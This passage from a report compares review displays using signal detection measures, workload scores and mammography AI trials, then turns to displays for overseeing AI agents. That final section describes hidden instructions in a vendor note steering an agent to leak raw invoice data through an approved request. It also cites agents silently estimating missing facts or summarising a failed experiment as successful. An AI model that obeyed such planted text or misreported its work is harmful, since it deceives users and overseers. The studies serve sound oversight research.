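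Memory is another weak point, because people usually give ratings after the task, when they have forgotten many of their moment-to-moment impressions. NASA reports that in two simulation studies, ratings people gave later, while watching a replay of their work, correlated highly with ratings they gave at the time. This is reassuring for a short trial with a replay, but it is weaker evidence that someone can rate a whole shift from memory. The correlation could also be high even if everyone's later ratings were ten points lower.

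The layout of the form can affect the score. Taylor notes in *Tipping the Scales* that researchers draw the scales differently and round the answers inconsistently. The performance scale runs from good to poor, which has confused some people, according to NASA's manual. Someone who means 20 but marks 80 on that scale adds ten points to the raw score, which is as large as many differences between displays.

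Ratings also depend on what the person has just experienced. After an hour with a smooth new display, the old one may seem worse than it did last week. Balancing the order in which people use the displays doesn't remove this contrast. If the old display seems worse after the new one, and the new one seems better after the old one, both orders exaggerate the difference.

Ratings from the first half of the trial avoid this problem because no reviewer has yet tried the other display. The four-group design described earlier already provides these ratings, but comparing different people is much less precise than comparing each person's own ratings of the two displays. With 12 reviewers starting on each display, and scores that vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. The average ratings would have to differ by about 16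 points for the first-half ratings alone to confirm a difference.

### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. While reviewing cases, the person also responds to something else, such as an occasional tone. Suppose people take 0.4 seconds to respond to the tone when they have nothing else to do, 0.9 seconds while using the old display and 0.6 seconds while using the new one. If hits, false alarms and reading time are the same with both displays, the new one probably leaves more capacity free.

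That inference fails if reviewers answered the tone faster by neglecting the cases. The evaluator should ask them to prioritize the review, then check that their hits and false alarms are about the same with and without the tone. The extra task can also add to the workload it is meant to measure. One remedy is to use a task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging routine messages. The choice of task also affects the result, because listening for a tone interferes less with reading a log than answering a written message does.

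Bodily signals can track changes in workload within a single case, without the reviewer having to answer questions. Researchers measure heart activity, pupil size, eye movements and electrical activity in the brain. Kuo and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which signals are most reliable, and that many of them need special equipment. Pupils also shrink in bright light, so a new display with a white background could make them smaller without making the work any easier.

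| Measure | Best use in a display trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Finding out how demanding the work felt, and in what way | Depends on memory, contrast and each person's idea of workload |
| Secondary task | Measuring spare capacity when review performance is equal | Can disturb the review |
| Bodily signals | Following changes from minute to minute | Respond to light, movement and stress as well as effort |

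Kuo and colleagues had AI agents forecast TLX scores before anyone did the task, then compared the forecasts with ratings from 162 people who drafted emails, shopped on a mock website or talked to an AI agent. The forecasts agreed best with human ratings when the agent had a human persona and actually carried out the task, but agents and people responded to different sources of workload. Such forecasts might help a team discard clumsy designs early, but they wouldn't show how a particular group of reviewers feels after three hours.

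### Lower workload with no count of faults

Atlas is a workspace from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for people who return to research that an AI agent did while they were away. It has the usual chat panel and file viewer, plus a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. It also adds a canvas that can arrange the agent's papers, hypotheses and experiments in six ways, such as a table or a timeline.

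In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed one agent run with Atlas and another with an ordinary workspace, for about 20 minutes each. Half used Atlas first. The median TLX score was 12.0 with the ordinary workspace and 8.8 with Atlas on a scale of 0 to 20, or 60 and 44 out of 100. Thirteen of the 14 reported less workload with Atlas, and the fourteenth reported slightly more. The reduction was mainly in mental demand, frustration and time pressure, even though the time limit was the same.

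The study did not measure whether participants found more faults. They worked through six open prompts, such as finding a decision they would have made differently and explaining whether the agent's reasoning was sound. The prompts had no answer key, so there were no hits or false alarms to count. Suh and colleagues say their results do not establish better verification accuracy. Because the time limit was fixed, the study also could not show whether people review faster with Atlas.

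Six of the participants used Atlas on their own research for a week. A chat summary had led one of them to believe that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is the kind of failure a monitor needs to catch, but the example is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many similar failures the six missed or how often they suspected work that was sound.

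The drop in workload is large and consistent, though some of it may come from contrast between the two displays. Each run also covered a different question from the participant's own research, and the runs reviewed with Atlas had about 20% fewer items on average (151 against 190). A gap that size could easily arise by chance with 14 pairs, but it could still have made the Atlas reviews a little easier. A repeat study could plant known errors in some of the runs, such as an experiment that failed without warning, and count how many of the errors people notice with each display.

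### Less time and less workload together

Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, scored people's answers as well as their workload. They tested a system for monitoring the air, temperature, light and noise in a university laboratory. Forty-two people used its dashboard and 3D model of the building, and another 43 used a version with an AI chat assistant, suggested questions and charts that changed to suit the request. Both groups had to find the worst readings over a period, look up the sizes of a light and two doors, and identify a faulty sensor.

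| | Dashboard | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for all tasks | 947 s | 641 s |
| Mean raw TLX (0–100) | 40.4 | 24.7 |
| Mean share of answers correct | 71% | 84% |

The differences in time and workload remained significant after a correction for testing four outcomes, but the difference in accuracy narrowly missed the threshold (adjusted p = 0.065, against a limit of 0.05). Accuracy still helps in interpreting the other two results, because people who give up early also finish sooner and may report less effort, but should get fewer answers right. After adjustment for familiarity with technology and use of AI, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from about zero to a gain of 22 percentage points, so the group with the assistant probably did not save time by being careless.

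Dividing correct answers by time gives a rough rate of 0.27 a minute with the dashboard and 0.47 with the assistant. People looked things up substantially faster with the assistant, but these rates don't measure how fast they caught faults, because only one of the six scored answers concerned a fault. For that answer, everyone knew that one of the sensors was faulty, so the task was in effect a single forced choice and gave no false-alarm rate. People finished it sooner with the assistant, in a median of 111 seconds instead of 173, and more of them identified the right sensor.

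The comparison has other weaknesses. Messi and colleagues gave the dashboard to the first wave of volunteers and the assistant to the second, rather than assigning people at random. They excluded about half of the responses in each group, mostly for being incomplete. The dashboard group worked with hourly readings, while the assistant group had six-hour averages, which leave far fewer points to search. Workload fell most, from 47 to 27, in the task of looking up dimensions, where the dashboard hid the control for selecting objects in the 3D model. Making that control easier to find might have achieved part of the improvement without any AI.

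## Displays that flag suspicious cases

The building-monitoring assistant helped people look things up. Other software picks out suspicious cases for the reviewer, for example by drawing a box around a shadow on an X-ray or putting a red label beside a log. In this section, "mark" refers to the software's choice and "flag" to the reviewer's, because the two often disagree. With this kind of software, the number of faults caught depends on the software's accuracy, the reviewer's accuracy, and how closely the reviewer follows the marks.

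### Two criteria instead of one

A reviewer who trusts the software's marks at all should flag a marked case on less evidence than an unmarked one. In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the software judges each case first, and the reviewer then applies a lenient criterion to marked cases and a strict one to unmarked cases.

Suppose the software marks 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, and the reviewer's own d′ is 1.5. Suppose also that faulty and sound cases are equally common and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Without the marks, the reviewer's best criterion is 0, which gives 77% hits and 23% false alarms.

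The display marks 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, so the best β is 20/80, or ¼, for marked cases and 80/20, or 4, for unmarked ones. Dividing the natural logarithm of each β by the reviewer's d′ gives a criterion of −0.92 for marked cases and 0.92 for unmarked ones.

| | Share of faulty cases | Share of sound cases | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | 80% | 20% | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |
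| **Unmarked** | 20% | 80% | 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
| **All cases** | 100% | 100% | | 85% | 15% |

The pooled rates in the bottom row are weighted averages. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the general formulas. If the software marks a share h of faulty cases and a share f of sound ones, then

H = h × Φ(d′/2 − c_marked) + (1 − h) × Φ(d′/2 − c_unmarked)

F = f × Φ(−d′/2 − c_marked) + (1 − f) × Φ(−d′/2 − c_unmarked)

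The pooled rates give a d′ of 2.06, but the reviewer's d′ is still 1.5 among the marked cases and among the unmarked ones. The marks have added the software's evidence to the reviewer's without making any fault easier to see. The reviewer also now catches fewer of the faults that the software misses, 43% instead of 77%.

The benefit depends on how the reviewer uses the marks:

| What the reviewer does | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
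|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the marks | 77% | 23% | 1.50 |
| Shifts the criterion half the best distance | 83% | 17% | 1.93 |
| Shifts it the best distance | 85% | 15% | 2.06 |
| Shifts it twice the best distance | 82% | 18% | 1.86 |
| Copies the software every time | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Copies the software on a random half of cases | 79% | 21% | 1.59 |

Every way of using these marks beats ignoring them, but only because the software is good. If the software marked half of all cases at random and the reviewer kept the same two criteria, hits would fall to 69%, false alarms would rise to 31%, and d′ would be 1.00.

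When faults are rare, both criteria should be stricter. In the earlier stream of 1,000 cases with 10 faults, where a miss was as bad as 50 false alarms, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 using the best single criterion caught 6.2 faults with 113 false alarms. With the marks and the best two criteria (−0.47 and 1.38), the same reviewer catches 7.6 faults with 90 false alarms. If each miss is counted as 50 false alarms, the total falls from 305 to about 208.

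The software marks 206 of those 1,000 cases, and only eight of the 206 are faulty. The marks are still as informative as before, because one marked case in 26 is faulty, compared with one unmarked case in 397. A reviewer who sees so few faults among the marked cases could easily conclude, wrongly, that the marks are useless. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) shows that the best ratio between the two values of β depends only on the software's hit and false-alarm rates, and not on the prevalence, the costs or the reviewer's own sensitivity. Here the best ratio is 16.

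Designers usually set the software's threshold for marking cases to give the software alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the software as one detection system and found that this setting is not the best one for the pair. They recommend setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. For example, a busy reviewer who opens only the marked cases can never catch a fault that the software missed. A more lenient threshold would mark more faults, but it would also give the reviewer more to read.

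The analysis above assumes that marks change only the reviewer's criterion. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment in which people seemed to have a different ROC curve when there was an alert, perhaps because they examined those cases more carefully. A display trial should therefore record which cases the software marked and calculate the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates separately for marked and unmarked cases. With 100 faulty cases and the software in the example, only about 20 faulty cases would be unmarked, so the hit rate for unmarked cases would be imprecise.

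### The best possible combined d′

Let d_R be the reviewer's d′ and d_S the software's. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that among faulty cases, and also among sound ones, a case that looks unusually suspicious to the software is no more likely to look suspicious to the reviewer. The best way to combine the two is to add their evidence, weighting each source by its own d′. The average for faulty cases is then d_R² + d_S² higher than for sound ones, and the standard deviation is √(d_R² + d_S²). Dividing one by the other gives

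best d′ = √(d_R² + d_S²)

To reach this limit, the software has to show how suspicious each case is. A yes-or-no mark discards some of that information. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest combined d′ for yes-or-no marks by trying many thresholds for the software, with the reviewer's criteria adjusted to match. Their results fit a simple approximation:

best d′ with yes-or-no marks ≈ √(d_R² + d_S² − 0.3 × d_R × d_S)

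| Reviewer's d′ | Software's d′ | Best with full scores | Best with yes-or-no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 |

A reviewer and the software together improve most on the better of the two when both are about equally sensitive. If the software is much better than the reviewer, the reviewer adds almost nothing, and a reviewer who trusts its marks too little will do worse than the software alone. If the software is much worse, a reviewer who trusts it too much will do worse than without it. Meyer and Kuchar therefore warn against assuming that an extra source of information must help.

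Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because faults that are hard for a person to see are often hard for software to detect too. If two sources have the same d′ and their evidence has a correlation of r, the best combined d′ is d′ × √(2/(1 + r)). Two sources that each have a d′ of 1.5 could reach 2.12 if they were independent, but only 1.73 with a correlation of 0.5. Software that finds the faults people overlook can therefore be more useful than software with a higher d′ that finds the same faults people do.

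Efficiency measures how close a pair comes to its limit:

efficiency = (observed d′ / best d′)²

The ratio is squared because, by the square-root rule, d′² grows in proportion to the amount of evidence. A pair with an efficiency of 0.5 does as well as an ideal pair with half the evidence. In the example, taking 2.06 as the best value, the reviewer who shifts the criterion half the best distance has an efficiency of 0.88, and the reviewer who copies the software on a random half of cases has one of 0.60.

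### How well people use the marks

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 people in three experiments whether images made of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The images were hard to judge because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. People working alone were right about 84% of the time. With advice from an automated aid that they knew was right 93% of the time, they were right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the aid.

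Their average hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 when they worked alone and 2.6 with the aid. The aid's own d′ was 3, so the highest d′ possible from combining the two was about 3.6, and the efficiency was about 0.5. Measured against the lower maximum for an aid that gives only yes-or-no advice, the efficiency was about 0.6.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only the aid's answer, "orange" or "blue". Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

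People shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average criterion was −0.54 when the aid's answer was "orange", which counted as the signal, and 0.60 when it was "blue". The best values were −1.19 and 1.19. People also shift their criterion too little when prevalence or penalties change.

However, the data fitted equally well with an account in which people who disagree with the aid give in to it some of the time, no matter how sure they are. A reviewer with two criteria will overrule the software mainly when the case looks very clear, while a reviewer who gives in at random will sometimes defer to it even when a fault is obvious. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the accounts in a task with numerical readings and found that a mixture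 of the two fitted best. The two-criterion model is therefore a better guide to how reviewers should use marks than to how they do use them.

People still perform below what is achievable when their aid is more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People did no better with the 60% aid than alone, and their efficiency with it was near its maximum only because there was so little to gain. The two better aids improved performance, but by much less than they could have. In a later experiment with 127 people, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An organisation would most want people to use an aid in those conditions.

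Realistic tasks have produced similar or worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images of bags with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They performed about as well as someone who copied the aid on a random half of the bags. Changing the timing of the advice or the prevalence of knives made little difference. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people used an aid very inefficiently. People seem to combine their judgements better with each other than with an aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2020), McCarley reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person with an aid.

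These experiments were short and measured average performance. Someone can underuse good advice overall and still follow bad advice in particular cases, as the physicians did when they gave up correct answers for a failing AI's wrong ones.

### Mammography in the laboratory

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas of a scan. Radiologists have used it for long enough that there is evidence from both laboratories and clinics.

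In one of the larger laboratory tests, *Accuracy and Interpretation Time of Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Blume and colleagues (2013) had 20 radiologists read 70 breast MRI cases with and without software that coloured suspicious tissue. A breast MRI examination can produce as many as 1,000 images. With the software, the hit rate rose from 84% to 91% for experienced readers and from 77% to 83% for novices, with no significant change in false alarms. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.80 to 0.83 for experienced readers and from 0.77 to 0.79 for novices, but neither increase was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues had planned the study to detect a gain of about 0.10, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 0.03. Part of the rise in hits may have come from readers adopting a more lenient criterion. Reading time did not differ significantly overall, although abnormal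 cases took about a minute longer with the software.

A more recent test measured the accuracy and reading time of fourteen American radiologists on 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. Each radiologist read the mammograms once with an AI system called Transpara and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Transpara marked suspicious areas, rated the whole examination from 1 to 10, and scored any area the radiologist clicked on.

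| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Hit rate | 83% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 21% |
| Reading time | 146 s | 149 s |

The increases in area and hit rate were statistically significant. The drop in false alarms narrowly missed significance, and the times were nearly equal. This is good evidence of higher sensitivity, because the radiologists caught more cancers without raising more false alarms or taking noticeably longer. The company that makes the software paid for the study.

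The gain was small compared with what the radiologists and the software could in theory have achieved together. On the normal model, the areas of 0.87 for the unaided radiologists and 0.89 for the software alone correspond to d_a values of 1.59 and 1.73. If their errors were independent, the best combined value would be √(1.59² + 1.73²) = 2.35, which corresponds to an area of 0.95. With the software's help, the radiologists reached 0.89, an efficiency of about 0.54. This is very close to the figure for the orange and blue dots, though the true limit for mammograms is surely lower than 0.95 because some cancers are faint for everyone.

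Radiologists also spent 11% less time reading examinations that the software rated 1 to 5, and 2% more on those rated 6 to 10. In ordinary screening about half of examinations would fall into each group, so the researchers expected reading time to fall by about 4.5% on average. This projection assumes that radiologists would treat a low rating in the clinic as they did in the test.

### Mammography in the clinic

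The results from clinics were much less encouraging for the older CAD systems. A 2015 study of US screening records compared mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and without it:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | 2.43 | 2.51 |

These figures show no benefit from CAD. The hit rate was two points lower with it, and the false-alarm rate was almost the same.

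Laboratory and clinical results can differ because marks are far more often right in a laboratory. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy women. In the set of 240 mammograms, it would mark 80 women with cancer and 28 without, so about three marks in four would be right. Among 1,000 women in ordinary screening, four of whom have cancer, it would mark about three with cancer and 199 without, so only one mark in 63 would be right. A radiologist who has just dismissed 60 false marks may pay little attention to the next one, even though it should shift the criterion as much as it would in the laboratory.

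Marks can also do harm by making radiologists demand more evidence before they report anything unmarked. In the worked example, the reviewer's hit rate on unmarked faults fell from 77% to 43%, but this was worthwhile because the reviewer caught more of the marked ones. A radiologist who has learned to ignore marks, but still takes the absence of a mark as reassurance, would miss more unmarked abnormalities without catching more marked ones. This would explain a lower hit rate with CAD, but we can't tell from the overall rates whether it happened.

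The way the comparison was made may explain part of the result. The US mammograms were not assigned to CAD at random, so the radiologists who used it, or the women they examined, may have differed from the rest. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by having the same people read the same images with and without CAD, but radiologists in a laboratory know that many of the images show cancer and that no patient depends on their answer.

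Defenders of CAD can cite a randomised trial in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It covered 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two radiologists and 3.9% with one using CAD, a small but statistically significant difference. If a second radiologist is expensive or unavailable, a recall rate half a percentage point higher may be acceptable.

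This is consistent with the US results, because the English trial tested whether CAD could replace a second reader, while the US study tested whether radiologists did better with CAD than without it. The English trial had no group with one radiologist and no CAD, so it can't show how many of the 198 cancers a single radiologist would have found without CAD.

Another defence is that the older software was not good enough, because it produced many false marks and newer systems based on deep learning produce far fewer. That is plausible, and we can infer little about the newer systems from the 2015 US results. But there is reason for caution, because people in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments gained much less than they could have even from an aid that was right 96% of the time.

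### The Swedish MASAI trial

The largest test of the newer software described here is MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden that used a later version of Transpara. Hall (2025) reports the main results in *Study*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice there. In the other group, the software helped decide how much reading each mammogram needed and supported the radiologists.

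| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 readings | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The last row is calculated from the others. A rate of 6.4 per 1,000 among 53,043 women is about 339 cancers, and 339 cancers in 61,248 readings is 5.5 per 1,000 readings. In the control group, about 264 cancers in 109,692 readings is 2.4 per 1,000 readings.

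These counts leave out the cancers that radiologists missed, so they do not give a hit rate directly. But chance decided which group each woman joined, so both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Finding 29% more therefore means the hit rate was about 29% higher in relative terms. The extra cancers included many small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The false-alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups. By the standard for comparing displays, more hits with no more false alarms and less reading is a clear improvement. The trial is much stronger evidence than the US records.

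The whole screening procedure improved, but not necessarily the radiologists' own sensitivity. The AI group averaged 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the control group. The trial changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, which mammograms got extra readings, and what the radiologists saw while reading, and any of these changes could have affected the number of cancers found.

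Much of the rise in cancers found per reading also comes from the lower number of readings. If the AI group had found cancers at the same rate as the control group, the figure would still have risen from 2.4 to about 4.3 per 1,000 readings. Only the rise from 4.3 to 5.5 comes from finding more cancers. To measure the radiologists' own sensitivity, the same radiologists would need to read the same mammograms with and without the software, as in the 240-examination study, where the gain was three percentage points.

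Cancers per reading also leaves out the time spent on women who are called back. Recalls are roughly the cancers found plus the false positives, or about 1,111 in the AI group and 1,029 in the control group. If following up one recall takes as long as 20 readings, the AI group finds 4.1 cancers in the time it takes to do 1,000 readings, and the control group finds 2.0. Including this follow-up time lowers the ratio between the groups from 2.3 to 2.0.

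The trial used one company's software and one brand of mammography machine. Swedish radiologists also recall very few women, about 2% in this trial. In a country with many more recalls, follow-up would take more of the total time, so saving reading time would matter less.

### When the software gets worse without warning

The best pair of criteria depends on the software's accuracy, which can change. An update may introduce an error, or the software may handle new kinds of case badly. A reviewer who doesn't notice the change will keep giving the marks the same weight.

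Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how quickly people notice that an automated aid has become less reliable. Sixty people inspected images of phone screens for scratches with the aid's help. During practice, the aid was right 75% of the time in some rounds and 90% in others. Over the next 100 cases, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. People checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought its accuracy had dropped.

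The table gives the estimated drop in accuracy needed for a 50% chance that someone had pressed the button:

| Cases seen | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 cases are extrapolations, because the largest drop tested was 10 points. In the fitted model, a typical person had about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point drop within 20 cases and roughly a 50% chance within 40.

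After 100 cases, people needed a larger drop in accuracy before they reported a failure in the aid that had started at 90% than in the one that had started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people more conservative about reporting a fault. People were stricter about reporting that the 90% aid had deteriorated, but they were also better at telling whether it had. In the model, the chance of a false report when nothing had changed is 31% for the 75% aid and 9% for the 90% aid, and the chance of a correct report after a 10-point drop is 91% and 94%, respectively. Treating these as false-alarm and hit rates gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the 75% aid and 2.9 for the 90% aid.

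A 10-point drop in accuracy doubles the errors of an aid that starts at 90%, from 10 in 100 cases to 20, but raises those of an aid that starts at 75% only from 25 to 35. Even a perfect observer would have trouble detecting the drop in a small sample. In 20 cases, the 90% aid makes about two errors before the drop and four after it, a difference that often arises by chance.

Real reviewers would probably take longer to notice. The participants knew that the aid might fail, had just seen how it normally performed, and checked every answer it gave. A reviewer at work may learn of a missed fault weeks later or never, and the loss can be large in the meantime. In the worked example, if a reviewer kept the same two criteria after the marks became random, their d′ would fall from 2.06 to 1.00, which is worse than working without the software.

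Checking the software directly is more reliable than waiting for reviewers to become suspicious of it. A team can run it on a stored set of cases with known answers, which takes no reviewer time. With 2,000 cases, the standard error for an accuracy of 90% is about 0.7 percentage points, so a five-point drop would be obvious after one run. The team needs to add recent cases regularly, because the software can keep the same score on old cases while failing on a new kind.

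## Displays for reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent that searches the web, edits files or sends messages usually leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of what it did and why. A reviewer can read the trace to check the agent's work, but traces are long and most steps are irrelevant to the result. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 recorded runs of web agents and judged that 297 of the 1,177 steps, about a quarter, helped verify the answer.

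In 2026 several research teams tested displays that condense the trace or point out its important parts. In these trials a case is a finished task or an action the agent proposes, and the reviewer flags it by rejecting it. The trials are small, and most omit at least one quantity needed to calculate effective throughput.

### The same catches in slightly less time

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Its ordinary display lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In a first study, 12 people found this display wordy and missed small errors that changed the result. For example, when they asked for the price of annual aquarium passes, the agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed.

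A second study compared three ways of summarising a run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. But they took 525 seconds per answer with the checklist and about 390 with the others. That works out at 2.9 wrong answers caught per hour with the checklist and 3.2 with the citations. These figures are only suggestive, because each summary was tested on different tasks, people thought aloud as they worked, and "insufficient information" counted as a correct verdict on some tasks.

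The final trial tested a new display that included the checklist. The display marks each requirement with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross to show whether the agent met it, and links to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology company, judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

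Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report accuracy, average times and average confidence, but not the four outcome counts. The counts below are reconstructed, and are the only ones that match both the overall accuracy and the overall average time for each display.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 24 faulty answers) | 13 | 13 |
| False alarms (of 24 sound answers) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
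| d′, with the log-linear correction | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| c, with the log-linear correction | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Faults caught per hour | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The large rise in d′ depends on two false alarms, both of which occurred with the old display. If false alarms were equally likely with either display, both would occur with the old one about a quarter of the time. A single false alarm with the new display would have reduced its d′ to 1.66. The difference in d′ is 0.77, with a standard error of about 0.78. That standard error is rough because it treats the pooled judgements of 12 people as one reviewer's.

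The equal number of hits is weak evidence that the displays are equally good at exposing faults. With 24 faulty answers per display, the result is compatible with a true difference in hit rate of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

The small gain in faults caught per hour comes entirely from the shorter review time, and may not carry over to ordinary work. People spent less time on faulty answers with the new display (232 seconds instead of 262), but slightly more on sound ones (211 instead of 204). If only one answer in 100 were faulty, the average review would take about 204 seconds with the old display and 211 with the new one. The new display could still be better overall if it prevented false alarms, which take time to follow up, but the trial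 is too small to establish that it does.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues emphasise that people found errors faster with the new display. Hits took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though the interval for that difference includes zero. The trial gives some reason to think the checklist can speed up review when faults are common, but it does not show that people catch more faults or that their sensitivity improved. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

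### More evidence and more refusals

Some agents pause before an important action and ask for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes why this approval step can fail. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

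The trial had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. The first display gave a short description of the requested action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but showed the combined effect of the earlier steps and the requested action, with links to the evidence. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

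Refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published counts with the log-linear correction.

| Display | Hits (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) | d′ | c | Median time | Raw TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 54 | 10 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Prompt with details | 68 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
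| Log in time order | 81 | 15 | 1.59 | 0.34 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 91 | 17 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Hits rise from 45% with the short prompt to 76% with the ledger, but false alarms rise too. The criterion falls by 0.56 (about four standard errors), and d′ rises by 0.52 (about 1.9 standard errors). People who saw more evidence clearly refused more readily, and they probably also became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. A reviewer with the short prompt's d′ and the ledger's false alarm rate would catch about 57% of the unsafe requests, so refusing more readily accounts for about 12 of the 31 percentage points gained. The standard errors are somewhat too small because they treat every decision as independent.

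Comparing the log with the ledger is more useful to a designer because the two displays contain the same facts. With the ledger, people refused ten more unsafe requests and two more harmless ones, and decided about five seconds faster. The difference in d′ is only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.27. After adjusting for differences among people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The time saving is better supported, though its interval almost reaches zero.

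The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each display. The ledger's statements were correct in this trial, but the software that would produce them detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, so a real ledger would sometimes leave out the fact that a reviewer needs.

By a rough estimate from the median times, people caught about 50 unsafe requests an hour with the short prompt, 31 with the log and 41 with the ledger. The short prompt had the highest rate even though people approved more than half of the unsafe requests they saw with it.

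Expected loss is a better guide here, because someone has to answer every request. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than those using the short prompt, but would raise about 58 more false alarms. Ignoring reading time, that is worthwhile if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But the rates would probably change, because people tend to approve more readily when unsafe requests are rare.

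### Lookups and corrected answers

The HANSEL display shows the pages a web agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. Reviewers can change a filter on the page to see whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check eight answers, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays also included the full trace.

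Participants had to submit the correct answer, not only judge whether the agent was right. When the agent was wrong, they did this in 17 of 28 trials with the ordinary display and 19 of 28 with HANSEL. When the agent was right, they did it in 25 of 28 and 27 of 28, respectively. These counts do not correspond exactly to hits and correct rejections, because a person who noticed that the agent had searched for apartments in the wrong city, but ran out of time to find the cheapest one in the right city, would count as a failure.

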